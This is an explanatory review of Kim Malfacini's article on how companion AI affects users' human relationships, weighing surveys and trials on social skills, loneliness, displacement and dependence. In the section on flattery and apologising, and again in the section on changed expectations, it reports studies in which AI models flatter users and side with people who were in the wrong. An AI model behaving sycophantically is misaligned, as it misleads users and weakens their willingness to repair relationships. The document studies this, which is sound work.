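# Kim Malfacini's paper on companion AI and human relationships

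## What the article asks and how it argues

Companion AI is software that people talk to as they would to a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner, often over months. In *The impacts of companion AI on human relationships: risks, benefits, and design considerations*, Kim Malfacini (2025) asks whether this software helps or harms its users' relationships with other people, and how developers should design it to help. The article appeared in *AI & Society*, volume 40, issue 7, pages 5527–5540.

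### Companions and assistants

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define AI companions as conversational systems meant for sustained social and emotional contact, unlike chatbots that answer questions or help with single tasks. Some work, including the philosophical overview *Ethics at the frontier of human-AI relationships*, uses the term "social AI" instead. The ancestor of these systems is ELIZA, a 1960s program whose limits showed quickly because it followed scripted patterns. Current companions run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation, and they can refer back to what a user told them weeks earlier.

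Replika is the best-known product built for companionship. A user gives the companion a name and a face, chooses whether it will be a friend or a romantic partner, and can write to it, call it, or see it through the phone's camera as if it stood in the room. Replika had 2 million users in early 2018 and more than 30 million by August 2024, according to *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025). Its maker, Luka, can change every companion at once. In February 2023 it removed sexually explicit roleplay from the app, an episode that *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) treats as a central case.

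Character.AI instead lets users choose among many personas, including fictional characters, mentors, therapists, romantic partners and characters users wrote themselves. Not all users are looking for companionship. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Character.AI users to describe their relationship with its chatbots in a few keywords. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots a year later, about 40% had initially described a supportive companion, about 44% a tool, assistant or system, and only 3.3% a romantic or intimate partner.

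OpenAI presents ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, as a practical tool and cautions against relying on it emotionally. But earlier research reviewed by Manoli and colleagues found that around a fifth of ChatGPT users also treat it as a social and emotional companion, while around a tenth of Replika users turn to Replika for practical help. When Manoli and colleagues interviewed 30 heavy users of the two products, roughly a third had used them for something other than their advertised purpose. Some used Replika as a diary or writing aid, and some confided in ChatGPT.

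What counts as companion AI depends on the question being asked. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) separate purpose-built companion apps from general models that people use for support, which suits their argument that companion products turn intimacy into a commodity through manipulative design. This distinction matters less for studying what happens to a user's friendships, so "companion AI" broadly covers any AI system that people make or use for an ongoing social relationship. The distinction matters again for design, because Luka decides how its companion should behave as a partner, while the maker of an assistant must first decide whether to support partnership at all.

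The choice of definition also greatly changes the estimated number of users. Nguyen and colleagues cite recent US surveys in which 10% of adults turned to chatbots for advice or emotional support, but only 4% for companionship. Among teenagers, 12% sought advice or support of this kind and 16% chatted with them casually. Zhang and colleagues cite another survey showing that roughly three-quarters of US teenagers have used an AI companion. Much of the gap probably comes from the survey questions, since many more people will have tried a companion at least once than use a chatbot for company now.

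### A question about other people

Malfacini asks how companion AI affects users' relationships with other people. Much of the philosophical writing on the subject asks instead whether an AI can be a friend at all. Lott and Hasselberger take up that question, and *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* asks a related one, whether a companion can sustain the norms of a personal relationship when a company runs it. Malfacini's question can be answered without settling whether an AI can be a friend. A user who wrongly believes that Replika cares about her may still become bolder with her colleagues, and a user with no illusions about the software may still neglect his wife for it.

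One of the Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed, a 41-year-old woman, said she did not know what she would do if a future partner made her choose between him and the chatbot, though she saw the two as complementary. For Malfacini's purposes, the relevant facts are whether such a person looks for a partner, what she expects of one, and how she gets on with the people she already knows. Her satisfaction with the chatbot is separate, since it could be high while all of these got worse.

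### The author and her employer

Malfacini works in product policy, on the rules for what people may do with a product. The Org's *Kim Malfacini*, a profile on a website of company organisation charts, lists her in that field at OpenAI. It also lists earlier product policy and governance jobs at Meta, public policy work before that at the solar company Sunrun, and a master's degree in AI ethics and society at the University of Cambridge, which she began in 2022. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, which reports on a Washington Post investigation, quotes her as a member of OpenAI's product policy staff.

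None of this makes the article a statement by OpenAI. Its bibliographic record lists Malfacini as sole author and gives no institution, so it is unclear whether she wrote in her professional role or as a student of AI ethics. The connection still matters because OpenAI has a commercial stake in what counts as healthy attachment to a chatbot, as it found out in August 2025, when it withdrew GPT-4o and then brought it back for a time after users complained. That stake is a reason to test the article's argument against studies by people who don't share it, though it is not in itself an objection to the argument.

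### Four areas, each with two directions

According to a machine-written summary, which may well simplify the article, companion AI could help or harm people in each of four areas: social skills, social motivation, moral capacities and personal well-being.

Companion AI could improve social skills (upskilling) if users practise difficult conversations with it and then manage them better with people. It could also erode those skills (deskilling) if users stop exercising them because the AI never requires them. A companion might strengthen social motivation, the wish to start and keep up relationships, by giving a shy person confidence, or weaken it by meeting the need that would have led that person to seek company. Moral capacities, such as patience and care for others, might grow if users practise them on a companion, or weaken if users get used to a partner that makes no demands of its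 own. A companion can improve well-being by relieving loneliness, but it can also create emotional dependence, a reliance that users find hard to reduce even when it harms them.

The areas affect one another. A loss of skill can reduce motivation, since someone who becomes worse at settling quarrels will probably find friendship less rewarding and want less of it. Expectations also link the areas. Zhang and colleagues cite Malfacini for the idea that a partner who is always available and attentive could change what users expect of relationships, and they add that the give and take of human company might then seem like hard work.

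### What the argument rests on

According to the same summary, the article draws on interviews and surveys of users, attachment theory, and comparisons with earlier technologies such as the telephone.

Attachment theory is a psychological account of why people form strong bonds with particular others. A small child runs to a parent when frightened and explores more boldly when the parent is near, and psychologists have extended this pattern to adult friendship and love. The theory suggests that a user who opens the companion app Replika after a bad day is treating it as a refuge. The user may then feel more able to approach other people, or may stay with the companion instead.

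Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina applied the theory to Replika in 2022, in a study based on in-depth interviews with 14 users aged 18 to 60. Later papers cite it for quite different claims. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* reports the suggestion that companions might replace family, friends and romantic partners through unhealthy attachment and addiction. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites it, along with a later study, for the finding that some users became more open and vulnerable with other people. Both can be true of 14 people, but the interviews cannot show which outcome is more common.

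The comparison with the telephone is a different kind of argument, based on how an earlier technology that changed the way people keep company affected their relationships. It is useful against the assumption that any new channel must drive people apart. But Zhang and colleagues identify a gap in it. Earlier communication technologies connect people with each other, which is how the telephone affected friendships, while a companion can take up a user's social attention with no other person taking part.

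A conceptual article like this one reasons from existing findings without collecting new data. It can make a mechanism plausible by showing that each step has some support, and it can help researchers decide what to measure, but it cannot establish how common or how large an effect is. Suppose an AI companion makes 20 of every 100 users slightly more confident with strangers and leads two to drop their friends. Both mechanisms are then real, and whether the product does more good than harm depends on the numbers and on how one weighs a little confidence against a lost friendship.

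A single person can show both effects. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* followed 16 young adults through diaries and interviews. One of them said her companion had taught her to pause before acting on anger, which made her more patient with other people. She also said she found it harder to comfort someone else after so much validation from the chatbot. The study presents such statements as perceptions, with a warning against reading them as causal effects.

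Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. They found signs of emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm to the user or the user's relationships in 10.5%. The sample came from 110 adults who were willing to share their chats, and it excluded transcripts that consisted only of roleplay, so the figures for all users of AI companions could be much higher or lower.

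### Three kinds of study

Researchers mainly use three study designs to test whether a plausible mechanism produces an effect, and these differ in how well they separate cause from coincidence.

Manoli and colleagues conducted a one-time survey of 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot. The Replika users scored higher on depression. Replika might have made them depressed, depressed people might be more likely to download Replika, or something else, such as a divorce or a disability, might have led to both. The survey is good evidence that the difference exists in this sample, but it barely helps us choose between these explanations.

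A longitudinal study returns to the same people later. Zhang and colleagues questioned 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after about twelve months. Since they knew how well each person had been doing at the start, they could ask whether heavier users ended up worse off than lighter users who had begun at the same level. In simplified form, their model is

later well-being = *a* × earlier well-being + *b* × later chatbot use + *c* × earlier chatbot use + other factors,

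where the other factors include age, gender and relationship status. A negative *b* means that people who used the chatbot more at the second survey were doing worse than their starting point, their earlier use and those other factors would predict.

This is a real improvement on a single survey, but it leaves more ambiguity than one might hope. Later use and later well-being come from the same questionnaire, so *b* could still partly reflect unhappy people turning to the chatbot. The researchers asked about time spent with other people in person only in the second survey, so they could not measure whether it fell. Of the original participants, 63% did not return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them, and the most intensive users were less likely to return. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but it can only partly account for differences that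 nobody measured.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign who gets the companion. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar on average in loneliness, temperament and everything else, including traits nobody measured, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the companion. Researchers can also vary the dose. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) do this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* with steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that turn a trait up or down.

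Trials have their own weaknesses here. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to fall in love with a chatbot, and people who use one for a few weeks because a researcher asked may react differently from those who sought one out and stayed for years. The result also depends on what the comparison group does, since using a companion might be better than an evening alone but worse than an evening with friends. If companions have the opposing effects Malfacini describes, drawing some users out and letting others withdraw, a trial could find an average effect near zero even though many participants' lives had changed. To detect this, researchers have to decide in advance which kinds of user to compare and recruit enough of each.

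## Judging whether a companion builds or weakens social skills

### The deskilling argument

Malfacini's concern about social skills is one case of a broader argument about tools that do people's work for them. *Rage against the authority machines*, a paper on AI systems that give moral advice, argues that people who hand a task to a device stop exercising the skill it needs and gradually lose it. A driver who always follows satellite navigation, for example, gets worse at finding the way. Losing a skill like map-reading hardly matters, because it is only a means of getting somewhere and the driver may pick up other skills instead. That paper follows the philosopher Shannon Vallor in treating moral skills differently, because exercising them helps to form a good character.

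Friends have to wait until the other person is free, listen when they would rather talk, give way sometimes, and apologise after a quarrel. Replika is available at any hour, needs no looking after and seldom objects, so talking to it exercises few of these abilities. A user who talks to Replika instead of spending time with a friend therefore loses practice, and losing enough of it, the argument goes, will leave the user worse at friendship.

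The argument depends heavily on whether time with a companion replaces time with people. Someone who gives up an hour of television for Replika loses no practice with people. The argument also seems stronger for a fourteen-year-old, who has yet to learn most of these skills, than for a fifty-year-old who has been resolving quarrels for decades.

*Conversational AI and Personal Growth* (Sharma, Vohra and Vowels, 2026) reviews 130 studies of chatbots in therapy, education and companionship. By its account, a companion has no vulnerability of its own for the user to respond to, and it offers little of what psychologists call rupture and repair, in which two people fall out and then mend the relationship. The review did not formally grade the quality of the studies, so it is more useful for identifying the practice users miss than for showing that their skills decline without it.

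### The upskilling argument

People who are anxious about conversation tend to avoid it, and so get little practice. With a companion, they can try an awkward sentence repeatedly without embarrassing anyone. This might also help an autistic person who is unsure how to reply to a remark, or someone who has few people to talk to. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* cites research in which people disclosed more about themselves to a computer than to a person, partly because they were less afraid of being judged. Users may therefore rehearse conversations they would otherwise never attempt.

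The argument also requires the skill to transfer, so that the user gets better at talking to people and not only to the chatbot. For anxious users, the low risk of talking to a chatbot could hinder this. *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency*, which compares asking people for help with asking AI, draws on the idea of a "safety behaviour" from cognitive behavioural therapy, which is something a person does to escape a feared situation. It brings relief, but the person never finds out that criticism is bearable, so the fear persists. Using a companion could be a first step towards talking to people if an anxious user goes on to have the harder conversation, or a safety behaviour if they don't.

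### Trials of practice

A fair test would measure the skill in conversation with people, before and after, and compare users with a similar group who did not have the AI:

effect = (skill after − skill before, with the AI) − (skill after − skill before, without it)

The subtraction removes improvement that would have happened anyway, for instance because participants had grown used to the test.

The closest trial tested Noora, a chatbot that a Stanford University team built to help autistic people respond with empathy. *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the researchers randomly assigned 30 autistic people aged 11 to 35 to use Noora for about four weeks or join a waiting list. The researchers asked users to do ten exercises a day, five days a week. In each exercise, Noora presented a remark, such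 as a complaint about a stressful job, and the user judged whether it was positive, negative or neutral and then replied. Noora showed confetti on the screen for a supportive reply and suggested an alternative to a poor one.

Before and after the four weeks, each participant had a 20-minute video conversation with a person, and independent raters scored the replies. The share of suitable empathetic replies rose from 16.67% to 50.94% among Noora users and hardly changed in the waiting group. The effect, roughly 34 percentage points, is large, but each group had only about 15 people. According to Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025), the person on the call was a member of the research team who deliberately made remarks that invited an empathetic reply. The test therefore closely resembled the exercise, and keeping a friend takes much more than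 replying well to such remarks.

In a smaller study, three autistic interns at a hospital started using Noora at staggered times, and job coaches tested them by working remarks about mistakes or stress into ordinary conversation. One intern replied with empathy in about half the tests before he started using Noora, and in 75% to 100% of them afterwards. Three people are too few to show how many others would benefit, but the study does show the skill appearing in conversations that the interns were not treating as practice.

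These results are not evidence that companions build social skills. Lynn Koegel, who helped start the project, told Dolan that Noora "was not designed to be a 'friend' replacement". It draws on 330 remarks that people had checked in advance, corrects each attempt at one particular skill, and does not hold open-ended conversations. Replika users mostly talk about whatever they like, without having their replies corrected.

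Two larger experiments suggest that feedback matters a great deal. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 people to hold three conversations each, comforting an AI partner that described a trouble such as losing a job or a death in the family. Only 2.9% of those who practised without feedback improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9.0% of those who watched two short instructional videos, 21.6% of those with an AI coach that commented on their conversations, and 26.3% of those with both.

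The experiment measured the skill with AI partners, so it did not test whether the skill transfers to people. The unassisted group is still informative about companions, because its members talked to a responsive AI and nobody corrected them. If anything, they had more relevant practice than a typical companion user would get, since they had to comfort the AI, whereas companion users usually receive the comfort.

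In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with simulated patients, with or without AI feedback, in a 75-minute session. They measured effects with Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference between averages by the typical spread of scores; 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. The counsellors who received feedback got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said (*d* between 0.32 and 0.39). Those who practised without feedback showed less empathy by the end than at the start (*d* = −0.52).

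Louie and colleagues suggest that counsellors who practised without feedback became less empathetic because the simulated patients reacted much the same to empathetic and unempathetic replies, which gave the counsellors no reason to keep making the effort. The patients were sceptical of suggestions, however, and counsellors both with and without feedback learned to make fewer poor ones. Some of the decline in empathy could be tiredness, since the study had no comparison group that skipped the practice, but tiredness is a poor explanation for the large gap in empathy between the two groups (*d* = 0.72). A companion that is equally warm whether its user is considerate or selfish probably gives the user just as little reason to be considerate.

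Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (a questionnaire about belonging and satisfaction with one's social life), or how participants thought the activity had affected their relationships.

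This is evidence against large effects in either direction over three weeks, but much weaker evidence against small ones. With about 78 people in each group, a standard comparison would miss a true effect of *d* = 0.2 roughly three times in four. These outcomes also didn't include a rating of how participants behaved with other people.

The same trial gives reason for caution about the user interviews and surveys Malfacini draws on. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had helped their relationships more, with a correlation of 0.71 by day 21, but their scores on the social health questionnaire showed no such link. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that people's descriptions of their own empathy did not predict how well they expressed it. A user who reports having become a better listener may be right, but confirming it requires asking the people they listen to.

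### Changed expectations of people

A companion could also damage relationships without weakening any skill, if users come to expect people to be as easy to deal with as the companion is. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, using two versions of the same language model. The sycophantic version supported whatever the user thought, while the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides.

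In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic AI or another version of it, then thought about raising the problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood (*d* = 0.18) and were more inclined to feel that they had talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26).

A longer trial randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those assigned an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks. Participants with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version. They spent no less time with people, but they seem to have compared people with the AI differently. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by other humans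 than by the AI, by 0.56 points, while the gap in the sycophantic group was 0.13 points.

These differences are small, and the researchers chose discussion topics on which flattery was likely to matter, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They also compared two styles of AI, so the satisfaction result measures the effect of flattery rather than of using a chatbot at all. But the AI had no name, persona or memory of earlier conversations. Companion apps have all three, and people use them for much longer than three weeks, so their effect could well be larger, though nobody has yet run a trial to test this.

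Higher expectations are not always harmful. Some of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* compared possible human partners to their AI partner, and several thought AI relationships superior. A woman who learns from a chatbot that she would like to be listened to may be right to turn down a man who never listens. But if she expects a partner who never gets tired or disagrees, she will turn down everyone. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask which standards had risen, because a general satisfaction score doesn't show this.

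### Rudeness and moral habits

Users can insult a companion without hurting anyone, but they may get used to doing it. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human is AI?*, told participants to praise ChatGPT, blame it, get angry with it or stay neutral while working on two tasks. The participants, who all supervised people at work, then answered an email from an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a critical testing step for a newly released product. Across 151 replies, those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it, with average hostility ratings of 2.08 and 1.21.

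The reported difference is between blame and praise, so some of it may come from praise making people gentler. The participants were also following instructions, and they wrote their emails shortly afterwards. The experiment is decent evidence that a tone can carry over from one conversation to the next, but it did not test whether months of voluntary abuse would change someone's character.

Talking to an AI may affect how users treat other people even if they aren't rude to it. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 1,261 people in total. Participants who had worked with an AI on a creative task later judged another person's work more harshly than participants who believed they had worked with a human. This could mean that AI makes people harsher, or that human company makes them kinder. For Malfacini's question,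 the second possibility is nearly as troubling, because a user who replaces friends with a companion would lose the benefit of human company.

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* distinguishes two explanations for how bots might affect the way people treat each other. People may repeat with humans the behaviour they practised with a bot, or contact with any bot may temporarily lower their empathy for humans. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which people who had faced an unfair algorithm in a game about dividing money became less willing to punish an unfair human. Because the experiment had no fair algorithm for comparison, its results fit either explanation. The first would give polite users little reason to worry, whereas the second would apply to every user.

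### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

The best-tested moral effect comes from AI agreeing with users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how much AI models flatter people. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

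They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who read the endorsement were 28% less willing to repair the relationship in one experiment and 21% less in the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI, and flattery reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 10%. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants in the flattering condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% in the critical one.

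A warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference to these results, and neither did telling participants that the reply came from a person. So a companion's friendly manner probably isn't what makes people less willing to apologise. The flattering replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which might partly explain the effect.

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral condition, so criticism may have made people more willing to apologise while flattery had little effect. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral AI, and their results tend to support this explanation. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering version did not lead participants to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Three weeks of flattery did not reduce intellectual humility either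 (*d* = 0.01).

Cheng and colleagues, however, left out a neutral condition partly because people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. If that happened in Ibrahim's study, both groups could have felt endorsed, and comparing them would show little. The two teams also measured different things, and a person can see the other side of a quarrel and still not want to apologise. On either reading, it helped people to hear that they had behaved badly. A companion that always agrees will never tell them this, though a candid friend sometimes will.

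## Judging whether a companion replaces human contact

### Relief that could work either way

Loneliness is unpleasant, which gives people a reason to look for company. Relieving it could weaken or strengthen the human relationships that Malfacini is concerned with. Suppose a man moves to a new city and talks to Replika every evening. He may stop feeling lonely and so never join the local running club. Or the conversations may lift his mood and make him less afraid that strangers will dislike him, so he joins. Researchers call it displacement when a companion takes the place of people, and stimulation when it leads the user back to them.

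Both effects begin with a companion relieving loneliness, which companions seem to do in the short run. In a week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), users became less lonely. The effect was marked from the first conversation but soon levelled off. Another study in the paper found that feeling heard explained more of the relief than the chatbot's performance did.

It is less clear whether this relief makes users less lonely overall. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) places users on a continuum by how far AI extends their abilities and social experiences. Users further along it felt more connected, but their general loneliness was much the same. If that is right, someone can feel close to a companion and still miss people, and would therefore still have a motive to seek them out.

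*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found signs of both benefit and harm in one group of students surveyed three times. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which predicted more loneliness later. Students who began with plenty of human support got more of the benefit and less of the harm, though students without such support have the most reason to turn to a chatbot.

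Earlier work cited in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite, since perceived isolation fell most among people who had few contacts or were socially anxious. Isolated users might get the most immediate relief and also suffer the most harm later, though this is a guess. The same paper cites Malfacini for a slower form of displacement, in which constant validation shifts users' preferences away from people.

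According to the machine-written summary of her article, Malfacini considers grieving people and adolescents especially exposed. Both concerns are plausible. A widow may find it easier to talk to a companion at night than to ring a friend who has already heard about her grief, and a teenager who spends every evening with a chatbot has less time to make friends. The main surveys and trials recruited adults, so they cannot test the concern about adolescents.

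### What Replika users reported in 2021

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and much larger survey of 1,006 students who had used Replika for over a month. The researchers ran it in late 2021, when Replika still combined a language model with scripted dialogues. Thirty students said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, and the researchers analysed this group separately.

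Among the other 976 students, 23% said Replika stimulated their contact with people and 8% said it displaced that contact. Among the 30, 37% (about eleven people) reported stimulation and 13% (about four) reported displacement. Stimulation was therefore roughly three times as common as displacement in both groups.

That ratio is encouraging but may not hold up. The figures come from written answers to an open question about how Replika had affected human relationships, and 69% of the larger group reported neither effect. Students who had quit Replika within a month were not eligible. Friendships also often fade without anyone noticing why, so users may find it easier to report a boost in confidence than a slow loss of contact.

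Ninety per cent of the students were lonely by the survey's measure, but Maples and colleagues could not tell whether loneliness had drawn them to Replika. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, 14 of 59 Replika users said they had started using it to combat loneliness, including one who was living alone and another who was in hospital. The survey may therefore have found so many lonely users because Replika attracts lonely people.

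### Trials of three and four weeks

Random assignment removes that problem, at least for the variable researchers assign. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect of Replika on loneliness or social health, but they did find one on social motivation. After a week, the Replika group scored 1.95 out of 5 on a scale of desire to connect, compared with 1.46 for the group playing word games. The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by day 21.

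This may not be evidence against displacement, although a companion that reduced the desire for company should have lowered the score. The score came from three questions about whether participants wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and the questions didn't specify from whom. Someone looking forward to that evening's chat with Replika could have answered yes. The researchers also compared the groups on five scales at three or four points each, so about one comparison would typically look significant by chance.

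The trial also involved only ten minutes of use a day. That leaves plenty of time for friends, so the trial could not show what happens when someone's use grows to three hours a day.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a larger trial with ChatGPT. It was a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, so it is not independent of Malfacini's employer. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to open-ended, personal or impersonal topics. On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so these changes could have come from something else, such as holidays or the season.

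The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, and socialised less, than their starting levels would predict. But participants chose how long to talk, with averages ranging from one minute a day to nearly 28, so random assignment doesn't help show that the extra time caused the difference. A bad month at work, for example, could keep someone at home and also give them more to discuss with a chatbot.

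What the researchers did assign had mixed effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. They also reduced socialising among people who already socialised little. This is the trial's most direct evidence of displacement, and it concerns the most worrying group. But it is one modest result among a great many tests, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

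Kirk and colleagues assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of one chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They then combined questionnaires on loneliness and social connectedness into a score for social health. Scores with the relationship-seeking versions differed from those with the relationship-avoiding ones by 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10).

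This is much stronger evidence of no effect than Guingrich and Graziano's smaller trial could give. A warm manner probably did not harm the average participant's social life within a month. However, this comparison could not reveal a harm that warm and cold chatbots share, or one that takes a year to appear.

### Emotional dependence

Some users may become dependent on a companion even if the average user loses no human contact. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, a user called Mike lost Anne, the chatbot he had created there. "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life," he said, as reported in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* Such grief is evidence of attachment but does not establish dependence, since people also grieve for friends who were good for them.

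Fang and colleagues measured dependence by asking about distress at separation and needing the chatbot. Scores were low after the first week, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. At the end of the trial, they were higher among people who had used ChatGPT for longer and those who had previously used companion apps such as Character.AI. Either group might have been more prone to attachment before the trial.

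Kirk and colleagues have better evidence about cause, because they assigned people to chatbots that behaved differently. They measured how pleasant people found the AI (liking) separately from how much they felt drawn back to it (wanting). In the first session, participants rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month and averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. People assigned to those versions also finished with a stronger wish for future AI companionship, by about 6 points.

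Some of the growing sadness was probably ordinary farewell, since most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Even so, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign of dependency forming. To express the added risk, they used the number of people who must be exposed for one more to be affected:

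number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

For every 23 people who used relationship-seeking AI rather than relationship-avoiding AI, one more fit the pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points. When participants also discussed emotional topics and the comparison group had neither, it was one more in every 11, or about 9 points. These are considerable effects for a few minutes of use a day. But the classification is based on the direction of two trends over a month. It is not a diagnosis, and someone who fits the pattern may have no trouble stopping.

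### A year with Character.AI

A month may be too short for friendships to lapse, so the survey by Zhang and colleagues is especially useful. About a year after first questioning Character.AI users, they asked the 439 who returned how much time they had spent with other people in person during the past week. Answers ranged from under ten minutes a day to over three hours. The researchers also scored how intensely each person used chatbots, based on time spent, the number of chatbots the person felt able to confide in, and how far chatting had become part of daily life.

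Their estimate of displacement has two steps, both in standard deviations. A user whose intensity was one standard deviation higher had 0.17 less in-person contact. A user with one standard deviation more contact had 0.14 higher well-being. Multiplying them gives the part of the link between chatbot use and well-being that runs through contact:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The estimate of −0.02 is small but distinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to −0.01. Well-being was the average of six ratings on a seven-point scale, and given how much those ratings varied, the estimate amounts to at most about 0.04 of a point. The product is small because each step is weak. Jobs, families and health all affect how much people see each other, and well-being depends on much besides company. Gender predicted contact better than chatbot use did, with a coefficient of −0.22 for being male.

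Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower human contact mainly explained the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, but by their figures it explained only around 30% of the link. The total association was roughly −0.08, and a direct association of −0.06 remained after they accounted for contact. The direct association was not statistically significant, but that is a poor reason to treat it as zero. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, it was −0.11 and significant, and contact explained about a sixth of the total.

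Even with an average this small, a few users could have serious losses. Zhang and colleagues add that displacement would affect other people, since a friend the user stops seeing also loses company. A survey of users alone would not measure that loss.

The direction of cause is a bigger problem than the size, because the researchers asked about contact only once. Someone whose closest friends moved away in spring might have turned to Character.AI in summer. The survey would record heavy use and little contact, just as it would if the chatbot had come first. The question also covered only face-to-face contact, including with colleagues. A person who began working from home would therefore seem more isolated, and nightly phone calls to a sister would not be counted.

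Intensity of chatbot use at the first survey did not significantly predict well-being a year later once the model included later use (−0.03, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.06). The researchers also simulated use at points between the two surveys, and the link with well-being weakened as they gave earlier use more weight. This pattern could arise because recent use harms well-being or because people talk to chatbots more when they are unhappy.

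The 63% who dropped out add to the doubt because they tended to start with higher well-being and heavier use. If the missing heavy users were mostly doing well, the survey makes chatbots look worse than they are, but if most had withdrawn from other people, it makes chatbots look better. About a quarter of those who returned (108) had stopped using chatbots altogether, so a year of Character.AI does not always lead to lasting reliance.

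### Reddit posts and interviews

A study led by Aalto University in Finland combined two years of Reddit data with interviews. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, companions gave users support, but using them coincided with more signs of distress in what users wrote online and, over time, could pull users away from important relationships. The research paper, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), calls the Reddit part a quasi-experiment, a design in which researchers look for a comparison that resembles random assignment without assigning anyone. This improves on a single survey, but researchers can adjust only for what they can observe. For example, a break-up may have led to both a user's distress and their use of a companion, and the user may never have posted about it.

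Reddit posts cannot show what share of companion users withdraw from people. One member may write twenty posts while another only reads. People who tried a companion and disliked it have little reason to join an enthusiasts' forum, and members may hesitate to criticise AI relationships in front of others who value them. But very attached users are probably more likely to join, which could make dependence look more common than it is. Small losses of contact may never appear in posts, since few people who see their friends slightly less often would describe that as replacing them.

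Interviews can reveal which change came first, which posts and surveys miss. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said that talking to her AI companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend, and another had become less concerned with finding a human partner. The study suggests that companions compete with human relationships for attention and emotional investment, and that because companions are easier, the compromises of human relationships may seem less worthwhile. These accounts are the clearest descriptions of displacement available, although the first participant might have said the same thing if she had already been losing interest in her boyfriend.

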